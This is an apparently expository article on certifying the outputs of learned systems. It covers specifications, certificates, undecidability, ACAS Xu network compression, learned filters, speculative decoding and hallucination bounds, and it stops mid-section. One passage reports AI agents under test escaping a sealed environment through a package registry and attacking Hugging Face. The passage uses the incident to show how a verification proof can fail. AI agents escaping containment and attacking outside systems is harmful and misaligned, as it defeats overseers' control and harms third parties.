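# Can the outputs of learned, approximate systems be certified as correct?

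## What it means to certify an output

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers choose a general form with many adjustable numbers, such as a neural network, and a training procedure tunes the numbers until the outputs fit the examples well. The language models behind chatbots and the networks used to analyse medical scans are both built this way. The trained system approximates the task. It is usually right but sometimes wrong, and a wrong output often looks just like a right one. Certifying an output means establishing that it is correct without relying on trust in the system that produced it. Formal verification, statistics and complexity theory each offer methods for doing this, but the methods establish quite different things. Most of their shared vocabulary predates current models and comes from checking ordinary software.

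### Correctness and specifications

An output such as 42 is correct or incorrect only relative to a question and a stated requirement that the answer must satisfy. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) expresses this requirement as a precondition φ(x), which the input x must meet, and a postcondition ψ(x, y), which the input and the output y must meet together. The two conditions make up a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct output for a given input. The system that produces y is the generator.

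A correctly sorted list y must be in order and contain exactly the items of the input x, each the same number of times. A few lines of code can check both conditions. The second is needed because an empty list also counts as sorted. *SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested seven language models on lists of up to 256 items. The models mostly got the order right, but on long lists they dropped some items and added others that weren't in the input. When asked to sort number words such as "one" and "two" alphabetically, o3-mini often converted them to integers first, so its output was sorted but contained the wrong items. Those models have since been superseded, but the same specification and check would work for any successor.

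Nobody has written ψ for "a fair summary of this report", because fairness depends on which points matter, and to whom. Researchers who evaluate summaries therefore usually test for faithfulness, a narrower property which requires the source to support every sentence of the summary. But whether the source supports a sentence can depend on how the sentence is read. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) discuss a one-sentence summary of a news story in which Angela Merkel warns that Europe can no longer depend on others "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". Grammatically, this can mean that Trump commented on both, which the source doesn't support, or that he commented on climate change and Brexit was a separate event, which it does.

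Human judges also loosen the rule that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) had five language models judge summaries sentence by sentence, then compared the results with people's verdicts on the whole summaries. On two of four benchmarks, the human verdicts tracked the average over sentences more closely than the strict rule, whichever model did the judging. On the other two, this held for three of the five models. Because the models could have been wrong, an annotator reread sentences that all five had flagged in summaries that people had judged faithful. The annotator found that 24 of 27 were unsupported on one benchmark, but only 5 of 10 on another. The effect seems real, though its size varies considerably between datasets.

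Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks by whether the input determines which outputs are correct. It does in a "fully verifiable" task, such as arithmetic or writing code to a complete specification. In an "ideally verifiable" task, the input is missing context that would determine the answer, as further tests might for a diagnosis. Creative writing and open-ended advice are "unverifiable" because correctness depends on taste or circumstances that have no fixed value, so even a complete input would not determine which outputs are acceptable. A task can have many acceptable outputs and still be verifiable, since many different programs can meet the same specification.

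This classification leaves out how much work it takes to check an answer. The number of primes below a billion has one correct value, but a reader given only a number can do little to check it except count again.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Given a specification, a guarantee about a generator F can take three forms, and much confusion about "verified AI" comes from conflating them.

- A guarantee *over all inputs* states that ψ(x, F(x)) holds for every x that meets the precondition. This is a property of the model.
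- A guarantee *on one output* states that ψ(x₀, y₀) holds for this question x₀ and this answer y₀. It is a property of the answer, wherever the answer came from.
- A guarantee *on average* states that ψ(x, F(x)) holds with probability at least α when x comes from some stated distribution of cases. It amounts to an error rate.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the gap between average accuracy and the correctness of a single output. A student, Bob, asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. He knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that is a guarantee on average and gives "no guarantee for any fixed input". The 10% of questions that the model gets wrong may be spread across all of algebra, or they may be exactly the kind that Bob asked. His question may also come from a different population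 than the benchmark's, in which case the 90% figure does not apply.

A guarantee over all inputs would cover Bob's answer, but he has only one answer and some time to check it, so a guarantee on that output is enough. A flight controller's outputs take effect before anyone can look at them, so its designer has to either establish something about the model in advance or put an automatic check between the model and the aircraft.

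Guarantees of different kinds can also be combined. Amit and colleagues propose pairing a model with a checking procedure that almost never accepts a wrong answer, whatever the question and whoever supplies the answer. The model's success at passing the check is measured as an average over the distribution of questions. If the model passes with probability at least β over that distribution, and the check accepts a wrong answer with probability at most s, the model is correct at least β − s of the time. Once the check has accepted an answer, Bob's confidence in it depends only on s. A low β would only mean that he often gets no accepted answer.

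### Certificates and checkers

Suppose a coach wants to split some players into two teams so that no two rivals end up on the same team. A program takes a list of rival pairs and answers yes or no, depending on whether such a split exists. A bare "no" doesn't help a coach who doubts the program. McConnell and colleagues, who treat the same problem as colouring a graph with two colours, have the program also produce a certificate, which is data that lets a checker confirm that the output meets the specification. The checker is whatever accepts or rejects the output, and it can be a procedure, a person or another model.

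The certificate for a "yes" is the split itself, and the checker confirms that it puts each pair of rivals on the coach's list on different teams. The certificate for a "no" is a ring of rivals with an odd number of players. For example, if Ana and Ben are rivals, and so are Ben and Carla, and Carla and Ana, then no split can work. Teams have to alternate around the ring, so with an odd number of players the last ends up on the same team as the first, their rival. The checker confirms that every pair in the ring is on the coach's list, that the ring closes, and that its length is odd.

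This checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts an output that violates the specification. It is also complete, meaning that it accepts every correct output, given a suitable certificate. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by rejecting everything, and completeness alone by accepting everything. Completeness here depends on the theorem that an odd ring exists whenever no split does. To believe an accepted "no", the coach doesn't need this theorem and only has to see why an odd ring blocks every split. A rejection is less informative, because the checker also rejects a correct answer if its certificate is garbled.

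The coach still has to trust everything that must be right for the certificate to mean what it appears to mean. This trusted base consists of the checking program, the compiler and processor it relies on, the short argument about odd rings, and the list of rivals. It does not include the generator. McConnell and colleagues turned to certificates because of a bug in their software library, LEDA. Its test of whether a graph can be drawn without crossing lines got some graphs wrong in version 2.0, and the next version attached certificates. Their reasoning does not depend on a human having written the generator, so it applies unchanged to a neural network.

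The trusted base also includes preconditions, which are easy to forget. For example, binary search looks for a number z in a sorted array. Its certificate that z is absent is a pair of neighbouring entries, one smaller than z and one larger, so the checker only has to read two entries. But if the array isn't sorted, z may be elsewhere in it, and confirming that the array is sorted means reading all of it, which binary search is meant to avoid.

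Many practical checkers are sound only up to some probability. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes an organiser checking a conference schedule that a language model has declared free of conflicts. The schedule has J requirements, and the organiser checks one at random. If there is a conflict, this check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, however persuasively the model defends the schedule. This is a guarantee about one output, unlike an error rate over many schedules, because the schedule is fixed and only the organiser's choice is random. The guarantee can be weak. With 200 requirements and a single conflict, 200 independent random checks miss the conflict about 37% of the time, whereas checking each requirement once would find it.

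People also make mistakes when they carry out checks, so the definitions need two numbers. A review is (δ, γ)-certified in this scheme if the available bounds show that it accepts a false claim with probability at most δ and accepts a true claim, honestly defended, with probability at least 1 − γ. Each extra check makes a false acceptance less likely but gives reviewers another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

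### A specification is not the world

A summary can be faithful to its source report, and so meet its specification, but still be wrong about the world because the report is false. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, distinguishes two kinds of verification that separate these properties. "Semantic verification" would establish that an output is correct about external reality, for example that a diagnosis is right or a legal brief is sound. It would require a formal description of the world, and Koomullil does not attempt it. "Computational verification" establishes that an output meets a stated specification given the inputs to the computation, for example that the weighted share of supported claims in an answer is exactly 82.3%.

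Koomullil illustrates the difference with a clinical tool that breaks a drug recommendation into separate claims, scores each against retrieved documents, and reports 95% support. One claim is that the patient's kidney function falls within the drug's permitted range, but the official label, which the tool retrieved, contradicts it. Koomullil proposes scoring contradiction as well as support, and attaching a machine-checked proof that the tool releases an answer only when the contradicted share stays under a threshold. But a language model supplies the scores, so if it misreads the label, the tool can release a dangerous recommendation even though the proof is valid.

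Koomullil sorts the assumptions behind such certificates into four tiers. The top tier holds the basic axioms of the proof software, the second holds standard theorems that nobody has yet formalised in the required form, and the third holds cryptographic assumptions. The lowest tier holds judgments by learned models or human experts, which cannot be proved mathematically. The list is useful because an auditor can see exactly what to doubt, but for the doctor, the certificate depends almost entirely on the lowest tier. Koomullil accordingly aims the method at settings such as patent analysis and clinical decision support, and excludes creative writing and open-ended generation.

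The gap also appears where no natural language is involved. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, examine an incident of July 2026 in which AI agents under test at OpenAI escaped from a sealed computing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. The agents got out through a package registry. In the model of the environment that the engineers had tested, the registry only fetched software packages, but the deployed registry could also send requests to other servers. Kang and Kim argue that the engineers could have validly proved that no escape was possible in the model, and the agents would still have escaped. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, likewise say that engineers must connect a verified property of a model to the requirements of the surrounding system before it gives practical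 assurance.

### What undecidability forbids

Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation that no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given property. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as it concerns what a program does rather than how its code looks. People sometimes cite it as proof that certifying software, including AI, is hopeless.

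Suppose a tool could tell whether any given program computes squares. Take any program *a* and any input *i*, and write a new program *t* that, given a number n, first runs *a* on *i*, discards the result, and then returns n². If *a* eventually stops on *i*, then *t* computes squares. If *a* runs forever, *t* never returns anything. We could then use the tool on *t* to find out whether *a* stops on *i*, but Alan Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the tool cannot exist. The same argument rules out a tool that could tell whether any given program contains no bugs.

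Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that always decides correctly whether an arbitrary program meets its specification. It doesn't prevent anyone from proving that one particular program meets its specification and giving the proof to somebody else to check. Checking a written proof is a finite task, confirming that each step follows from earlier ones, and proof assistants such as Lean do it mechanically. The theorem also allows tools that sometimes answer "don't know" and tools that accept only programs written in a restricted form. A neural network of fixed size, run for a fixed number of steps, is a restricted program in this sense. Its behaviour is decidable in principle, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required. Kang and Kim make the same point about physical computers. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so someone could in theory inspect them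 all, but a hundred bits already give about 10³⁰ states.

Checking a single output is often decidable. For example, we can check whether one list is a sorted version of another by comparing the two lists, without analysing the program that did the sorting. Undecidability returns when the output is itself a program and the specification concerns what that program does on every input.

### Refuting and confirming a universal claim

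A guarantee over all inputs is a claim that something never happens. Kang and Kim express the safety of a program P as the statement that, for every input x and every number of steps s, running P on x for s steps produces no violation. One violation refutes this statement, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the program again. No finite number of clean runs proves it, because the next input may produce a violation. Logicians call a statement of this form Π₁. Its negation is a Σ₁ statement, which asserts that something exists and can be established by a single example. The statement that a given sentence has a proof is Σ₁, because one valid proof establishes it.

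Error-free runs on randomly drawn cases support a guarantee on average, in the form of a bound on the error rate. Showing that a violation never occurs takes a proof. The usual kind of proof covers infinitely many runs without checking each one. It identifies an invariant, a property that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out any violation. For example, a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 will never show 7, because it always shows an even number.

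Such a proof has a trusted base of its own, and Kang and Kim list four conditions for it. The software that checks the proof must be sound, and the mathematical theory behind it must be consistent. The formal definition of a violation must capture what people meant by one. The fourth condition, which failed in July 2026, is that the deployed system must be unable to do anything that its mathematical model cannot.

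Better generators do not remove the asymmetry between successful and failed searches. Kang and Kim consider any computable method that proposes candidates, such as attacks on a program or proofs of a theorem, together with a checker that tests each one and a rule for when to give up. A success is conclusive, but when the underlying question is undecidable, every such combination gives up on infinitely many problems that have a solution, however well trained the proposer is. This matters little in mathematics, where few people take a failed search as evidence that a theorem has no proof. It matters more in security, because defenders who find no attack tend to keep relying on the system.

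## Why learned systems give up exactness for speed and size

Engineers sometimes replace a program that gives exact answers with an approximation because the exact program needs too much memory or takes too long. A well-documented case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues an advisory once a second to turn or to carry on. Its designers computed the advisories in advance and stored them in large tables, which several groups have since tried to compress into neural networks. Because the tables amount to a complete specification, anyone who has them can count how often a network gives the wrong advisory. Few learned systems can be checked this way.

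### The exact tables

Seven quantities describe an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: the distance and direction to it, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", which calls for no action, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right. The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with stated probabilities. They then used dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes, to score every advisory in every state, weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of needless alerts.

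The result took up hundreds of gigabytes. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, report that thinning the grid by a factor of 180 still left more than 2 GB. They wanted less than 120 MB so the system could run on older aircraft computers. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, describe a larger version with five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each table covers 10 values of the time variable, 41 distances, 39 values for each of two angles and 12 for each of two speeds. That makes 89.8 million states per table, which take up 944 MB.

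In the simplest case, ACAS Xu rounds the encounter to the nearest state on the grid, reads the five scores and issues the advisory with the best score. Real sensors are noisy, so the system uses several weighted estimates of the state and averages their scores. When there are several intruders, it combines their scores, for example by considering only the worst case. Both steps need the scores, so storing only the best advisory for each state would not be enough.

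### Forty-five small networks

Julian and colleagues trained a network to take the seven quantities as input and return the five scores. Only the network's weights need to be stored, about 600,000 numbers or 2.4 MB. Training with the usual objective, squared error, produced scores close to the table's, but the best two advisories often have nearly equal scores, and small errors changed which one ranked first. Where the table's advisory was a turn, the network gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time. They then increased the penalty for underestimating the best advisory or overestimating any other, and agreement on turns rose to 90–94%. Over all states, the network's advisory differed from the table's in 2.02% of cases.

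This network saved space but took 50 times as long to run as looking up the table, a serious problem for a system that may have to evaluate hundreds of states within a second when 30 intruders are around. Julian and colleagues therefore split the job among 45 networks, one for each combination of nine time values and five previous advisories. Each has about 11,000 weights, and only one has to run for any given state, which brought the running time to 3% below the table's. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which presented a method for proving properties of such networks, had already put the size of the 45-network array at less than 3 MB. The array was a proposed replacement for the tables, and Julian and colleagues noted that using neural networks in safety-critical certified avionics would be unprecedented.

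The first array did worse than the table in simulated flights, with 1.85 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters against 1.47. Two changes to the training fixed this. First, the researchers removed a penalty from the training data and added it to the networks' output afterwards, using a short formula that gives it exactly. The table applies this penalty to "clear of conflict" after a turn advisory if the aircraft would otherwise pass within 4,000 feet of each other. The penalty makes the scores jump abruptly, and the networks had blurred the jump. Second, the researchers trained the networks on the advice that results after the system applies its run-time adjustments to the scores.

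In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had 1.451 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters and the table had 1.472. If every encounter counts equally, those rates amount to 1,451 and 1,472 near-collisions, a difference small enough to treat as a tie. The networks raised alerts in fewer encounters (65% against 67%) but reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often (3.1% against 2.7%).

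### Why simulation and direct comparison disagree

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, with the tables state by state. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of states where the correct advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of states where it was a turn.

This is compatible with the good simulation results because the simulations counted near-collisions, and a network can disagree with the table without causing one. It may advise a weak left turn instead of a strong one, or advise the turn a few seconds early, and it can correct the advisory a second later. In one of the 2018 encounters, the networks alerted seven seconds before the table would have and avoided a near-collision that the table did not. Julian and colleagues suggest that a network, being a continuous function, fills the gaps between grid points better than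 rounding to the nearest one. So the networks can meet a specification of few near-collisions in encounters like these without meeting one that requires the same advisory as the table in every state.

A network's overall accuracy also depends on the mix of states. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021) found that about 95% of the advisories at ranges above 10,000 feet are "clear of conflict", but only 15% of those below 5,000 feet. An average over the whole table therefore mostly reflects the easy, distant cases. If nine states in ten called for no action, a network that matched the table in 98% of those states and 60% of the rest would still score 94% overall.

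The networks almost certainly learned from a different version of the tables. The 2018 table had 120 million states, whereas the five tables of 2026 have about 449 million. Julian and colleagues also revised their table partway through the project because it tended to break off an alert and then start it again. The public networks cover nine values of the time variable, and the tables of 2026 have ten. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) call the public networks an early prototype. These networks also differ slightly from the ones in the 2018 paper, with 50 units per layer instead of 45. The industry standard for ACAS Xu, which Boniol and colleagues cite, dates from December 2020, three years after *Reluplex* described the array.

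Boniol and colleagues treat the disagreements as approximation error, but some of them must be differences between tables. They also don't state whether each network, built for a single value of the time variable, was tested only on states with that value. A network trained without the separately computed penalty would output "clear of conflict" too often, but this can't explain the lowest agreement on turns, 57%. The penalty applies only after a turn advisory, and the 57% comes from the network for encounters with no previous turn. The 57–70% figure is therefore a poor measure of what compression loses. The 90–94% that Julian and colleagues measured for their single large network is a better one, because they compared the network with the table it had learned from. Even so, that network gives a different advisory in 6–10% of the states where the table calls for a turn.

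The simulations can miss rare failures. Bak and Tran searched backwards from collisions for starting positions that lead to them, assuming perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. They usually found one in under a minute. They also ran 150 million random simulations with both aircraft at the same altitude. In those runs, the fastest aircraft to collide under the networks' guidance was flying at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. Bak and Tran didn't test the tables on the same encounters, so these collisions are evidence about the networks' safety but not about how closely the networks copy the tables.

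### Exact compression with decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues challenge the assumption behind the case for approximation, that nothing exact would fit. They use binary decision diagrams, a data structure much older than the networks. A diagram works through a series of yes-or-no questions, like a decision tree, but stores identical parts of the tree only once.

A full tree for the rule "y, and at least one of x and z" that asks about x, then z, then y has seven question nodes: one for x, two for z and four for y. If x and z are both false, the answer is no whatever y is, so the y node on that path can be removed. The other three y nodes do the same thing, so the diagram keeps one and points every path to it. If x is true, both answers about z now lead to that same y node, so the z node on that path can be removed too. The remaining three nodes give the same answer as the full tree for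 every input. The number of nodes left depends on the order of the questions, and asking about x, then y, then z leaves four.

To build a diagram for ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues wrote each state as 30 bits in Gray code, where neighbouring values differ in only one bit, so that neighbouring states are more likely to share nodes. An automatic search for a better order of questions then cut one diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. They turned the diagrams into C code and checked it against every entry in the ACAS Xu tables. The table below gives their results. The times were measured on a desktop computer, using the ACAS Xu tables that apply after a strong right turn.

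| Representation | Memory per table | Mean time | Longest time | Agreement with the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 7,964 µs | By definition |
| Networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs | 92–99% of no-action states, 57–70% of turn states |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 µs | 2,640 µs | Every state |

The diagrams use four to six times as much memory as the networks, but still very little. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams were 25 to 70 times faster on average (7 microseconds against 514 on the slowest board). These timings are rough. The reported time for the fastest network run on the desktop is 0.009 microseconds, which is too short for the roughly 13,000 multiplications involved. But the ranking is the same on every machine.

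Much of the diagrams' saving comes from keeping only the winning advisory and dropping the scores. With five possible advisories, an arbitrary list of 89.8 million of them takes about 2.3 bits per state, or 26 MB. Dropping the scores therefore shrinks each table by a factor of 36 before any compression, and the diagram shrinks it by another factor of 9 to 14. Without scores, the system can't combine advice about several intruders, so Boniol and colleagues limit their claim to encounters with one. The averaging over uncertain sensor readings that Julian and colleagues describe also needs scores. The networks, by contrast, provide approximate scores. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the winning advisory's score to the diagrams would take about 15 more bits, and they expect this to make the diagrams substantially larger.

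Exact compression works here because the input is a finite grid on which large connected regions share the same advisory. Most possible tables have no such pattern. There are 5ᴺ possible tables that assign one of five advisories to each of N states, so no exact method can compress more than a tiny fraction of them below 26 MB. For photographs or sentences, there are too many possible inputs for anyone to tabulate the right answers, so there is no exact table to compress.

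An exact copy also keeps the original's faults. Boniol and colleagues tested the tables against ten properties that *Reluplex* had proposed for the networks, such as advising a turn when an intruder approaches head-on. Four of these properties fail in at least one table.

### Networks with an exact fallback

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* that it may be impossible to prove that a network always does what it should, because it sometimes makes errors. Another approach is to accept the errors, find them all in advance, and store the right answers for those cases. Engineers call the stored part a safety net. A small program checks whether each incoming encounter is among the stored cases. If it is, the system uses the stored advisory. Otherwise, it runs the network.

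Damour and colleagues divided the space of encounters into boxes whose corners are the table's grid points. They used verification tools to check that, throughout each box, the network gives only advisories that the table allows there, and they put every box that failed into the safety net. The check also covers states between the grid points, but they ran it only for fixed speeds and aircraft at the same altitude.

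Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, instead ran their networks on every grid point and stored a correction for each error. They worked with two simplified open-source systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical manoeuvres. The networks were right in 99.65% of horizontal states and 97.77% of vertical ones, and with the stored corrections both systems match their tables at every grid point. For states between grid points, they use the nearest grid point. A less accurate network would need more corrections, but the combined system would be just as correct. The safety argument therefore depends only on the table, the test run, and the software that executes the network and looks up the corrections.

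The memory savings are less convincing. The horizontal system takes 4.76 MiB and the vertical one 222.83 MiB, which Christensen and colleagues compare with at least 4 GiB for the full ACAS X tables. But these simplified systems have only 2.2 million and 36.5 million states. Since the networks return only an advisory, plain arrays with one byte per state could replace the two systems and would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. The vertical system is larger than its array mainly because each stored correction takes about 280 bytes. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a tighter format would shrink that system to 20 MiB, but an array with four bits per state would still be slightly smaller. They present the work as a demonstration of the method, and it does show that the method gives exact results, but whether it saves memory on the full tables remains open.

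### What a tolerated error saves, in bits

For one common task, mathematicians know precisely how much memory a program can save by allowing a given rate of errors. Suppose a program has to store a million keys, each a 64-bit number, and check whether a given number is among them. There are C(2⁶⁴, 10⁶) possible sets of keys, where C(U, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from U. An exact representation must be different for each set, so it needs at least log₂ C(2⁶⁴, 10⁶) bits, or about 45.5 bits per key. This is less than 64 because the order of the keys doesn't matter.

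A Bloom filter, invented in 1970, gives up some exactness when testing whether a key is in a set. It never misses a stored key, but it sometimes gives a false positive. The filter is an array of bits that all start at 0. To store a key, the program uses several hash functions, which scatter keys over the array as if at random, to choose positions for the key, and sets the bits there to 1. To look up a key, it checks that key's positions. If any of them holds a 0, the key is certainly not in the set. If they all hold a 1, the key is probably in the set, but the result may be a false positive because other keys can together have set those bits.

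Limasset (2026), in *ZOR filters*, says that a well-tuned Bloom filter uses 1.44 × log₂(1/ε) bits per key, where ε is the false-positive rate. At a rate of 1%, this is 9.6 bits, so a million keys take 1.2 MB instead of 5.7 MB. The length of the keys doesn't affect the filter's size. No filter can use much less than log₂(1/ε) bits per key, or 6.6 bits at 1%.

*Static Retrieval Revisited* (2025) proves this limit by imagining that Alice wants to send Bob a set of keys. She first sends him a filter, which rules out all but a fraction ε of the possible numbers. She then only has to tell him which of the remaining numbers are keys, which saves about log₂(1/ε) bits per key. If the filter took fewer bits than this saving, the two messages together would be shorter than the minimum needed to send the set exactly, which is impossible.

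Programs often use such a filter to avoid slow work. A database can keep its keys on disk and a Bloom filter in memory. It skips the disk when the filter returns no, and otherwise reads the disk to get the exact answer. False positives slow the database down but never produce a wrong result.

### Learned filters

A Bloom filter ignores any pattern in the keys. If most of the keys have something in common, as the addresses of malicious websites might, a model could learn to recognise them and take up less space than the filter. But the model would miss some keys. *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters, and Optimizing by Sandwiching* (Mitzenmacher, 2019) analyses a design that fixes this. The model gives each queried item a score, and the program answers yes if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it checks a small backup Bloom filter, which holds the keys that score below the threshold. Every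 stored key therefore gets a yes from either the model or the backup filter, however bad the model is, although a worse model requires a larger backup filter.

The backup filter does not correct the model's false positives. If the model wrongly accepts a fraction α of the queries for numbers outside the set, and the backup filter has a false-positive rate of β, the overall false-positive rate is α + (1 − α)β. This rate cannot fall below α, which depends on the queries people make.

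Mitzenmacher gives the example of 1,000 keys below one million, half of them between 1,000 and 2,000 and the rest scattered at random. The model learns to accept everything between 1,000 and 2,000, including about 500 numbers that are not keys. It wrongly accepts about 0.05% of queries if they are spread evenly below one million, and about 0.5% if they are spread evenly below 100,000. (Mitzenmacher's own figures are lower, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but also rise tenfold.) If all the queries fall between 1,000 and 2,000, the model wrongly accepts every one that is not a key.

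An ordinary Bloom filter's false-positive rate comes from the randomness of its hash functions, so it holds for any queries chosen without knowledge of those functions. For a learned filter, Mitzenmacher proves only that the rate measured on test queries will be close to the rate on future queries if both sets of queries come from the same distribution. The learned filter thus has one guarantee that covers every stored key and another, on false positives, that holds only on average. Mitzenmacher points out that in security applications the queries may well resemble the stored keys, which is when the model is most likely to be wrong.

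*How to Train Your Filter* (Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey, 2026) compared learned filters with two recent designs that use no model. When the queries resembled the training data, learned filters had up to 100 times fewer false positives than the others. When a few queries came up very often, a learned filter's false-positive rate could jump from 1% to over 40% as the researchers gave it more memory. Running the model also made lookups up to 10,000 times slower. Adaptive filters, one of the two designs without a model, correct themselves after each false positive. They keep their error rate bounded for any sequence of queries, and they were the fastest of the three designs. As with ACAS Xu, a conventional design is hard to beat outside the conditions the learned version was trained for.

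### Speculative decoding

Language models use a similar division of labour to gain speed without changing their output distribution. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution, and a large model is slow because every new token takes a full pass through the network. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the large model then computes its own probabilities for all of them in a single pass. If the small model gave a drafted token probability q and the large model gives it p, the program keeps the token with probability p/q, or always if p is at least q. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave too little probability, in proportion to the shortfall p − q. For example, if the small model gives "cat" probability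 0.6 and "dog" 0.4, while the large model gives them 0.3 and 0.7, the program keeps a drafted "cat" half the time and otherwise replaces it with "dog". "Cat" then appears with probability 0.3 and "dog" with 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, as in the large model. A poor draft slows generation but doesn't alter the distribution. The guarantee covers only the match to the large model's distribution, so any errors that the large model would make remain.

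## Why language models err even on correct training data

Some of the errors that speculative decoding leaves in place come from false statements in the training text, but a language model would make others even if the text were all true. It can store only a small part of the text, which itself leaves out many things people ask about. Researchers call a plausible but false output a *hallucination*. Since 2023 they have proved several theorems about when hallucinations must occur. Most of these theorems establish something narrower than the conclusion some people have drawn, that hallucination is inevitable.

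### How much a model can store

A model can complete a sentence correctly without having stored it, so it is hard to measure how much the model has memorised. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided this problem by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048 (11 bits per token), so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. A compression program using the trained model needs fewer bits to encode a sequence when the model gives it a higher probability, and the number of bits saved measures how much the model has stored. As the researchers added sequences, the total saving rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (an adjustable number in the network).

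At that rate, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. Developers have trained a model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Storing a birthday takes log₂ 365 ≈ 8.5 bits, as much capacity as the model has for about 4,400 tokens of training text. A model can predict much of ordinary text from general patterns of grammar and usage, which it only has to learn once. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more real text than the models could memorise, the models stored less about individual passages and got better at predicting new ones. But a model can't work out a birthday from general patterns, so it has to store each one separately.

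The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is rough. It comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and it is a lower bound on capacity because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to a different family of small networks and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits, based on invented facts. It also cites an estimate that storing every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters. By any of these estimates, an 8-billion-parameter model can't hold its training text.

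A model also needs memory to recognise which questions its stored facts don't cover. Suppose it stores the birthdays of a million people and should mistake at most 1% of other names for names on the list. By the same limit that applies to Bloom filters, telling the names apart takes at least 6.6 bits per person, on top of the 8.5 for the date. Without those extra bits, the model will produce a date for any name.

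### From generating statements to classifying them

More memory would not help a model with facts that its training text leaves out. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a minimum error rate by comparing the task of generating valid statements with the task of telling valid statements from false ones.

They divide the plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. The training text comes from a distribution p that contains only valid statements. The trained model is another distribution, and its error rate, err, is the probability that it generates a statement in E. In the classification task, a coin toss decides whether the next statement is a valid one drawn from p or an error drawn at random from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier, by accepting a statement if the model would generate it with probability above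 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If this classifier is wrong at a rate of err_iiv (for "is it valid"), then

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements that the classifier accepts and how often those statements occur in p.

The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. When the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's share of the test, 1/(2|E|). When the classifier rejects valid statements, the model must still generate rejected statements as often as they occur in p, to within the gap δ. The model generates each valid statement among them with probability at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|. The other rejected statements it generates are false.

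For example, suppose p mentions 1,000 people equally often. There are 1,000 true statements about their birthdays and 364,000 false ones. Suppose also that the model has learned 500 of the birthdays. It states each of these with the right frequency and spreads the other half of its probability evenly over all dates for the other 500 people. Each statement about those people gets probability 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects the 500 true ones among them. These 500 statements make up a quarter of the test, and δ is zero. The inequality then gives an error rate of at least 0.5 − 0.003, or 49.7%, and the actual rate is 49.9%.

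A model that only repeated the 500 birthdays it had learned would make no errors. The classifier would still fail on a quarter of the test, but δ would be 0.5, because accepted statements would make up all of the model's output and only half of p. The minimum error rate given by the inequality would then be below zero, so the inequality would no longer imply any errors.

### Facts that appear only once

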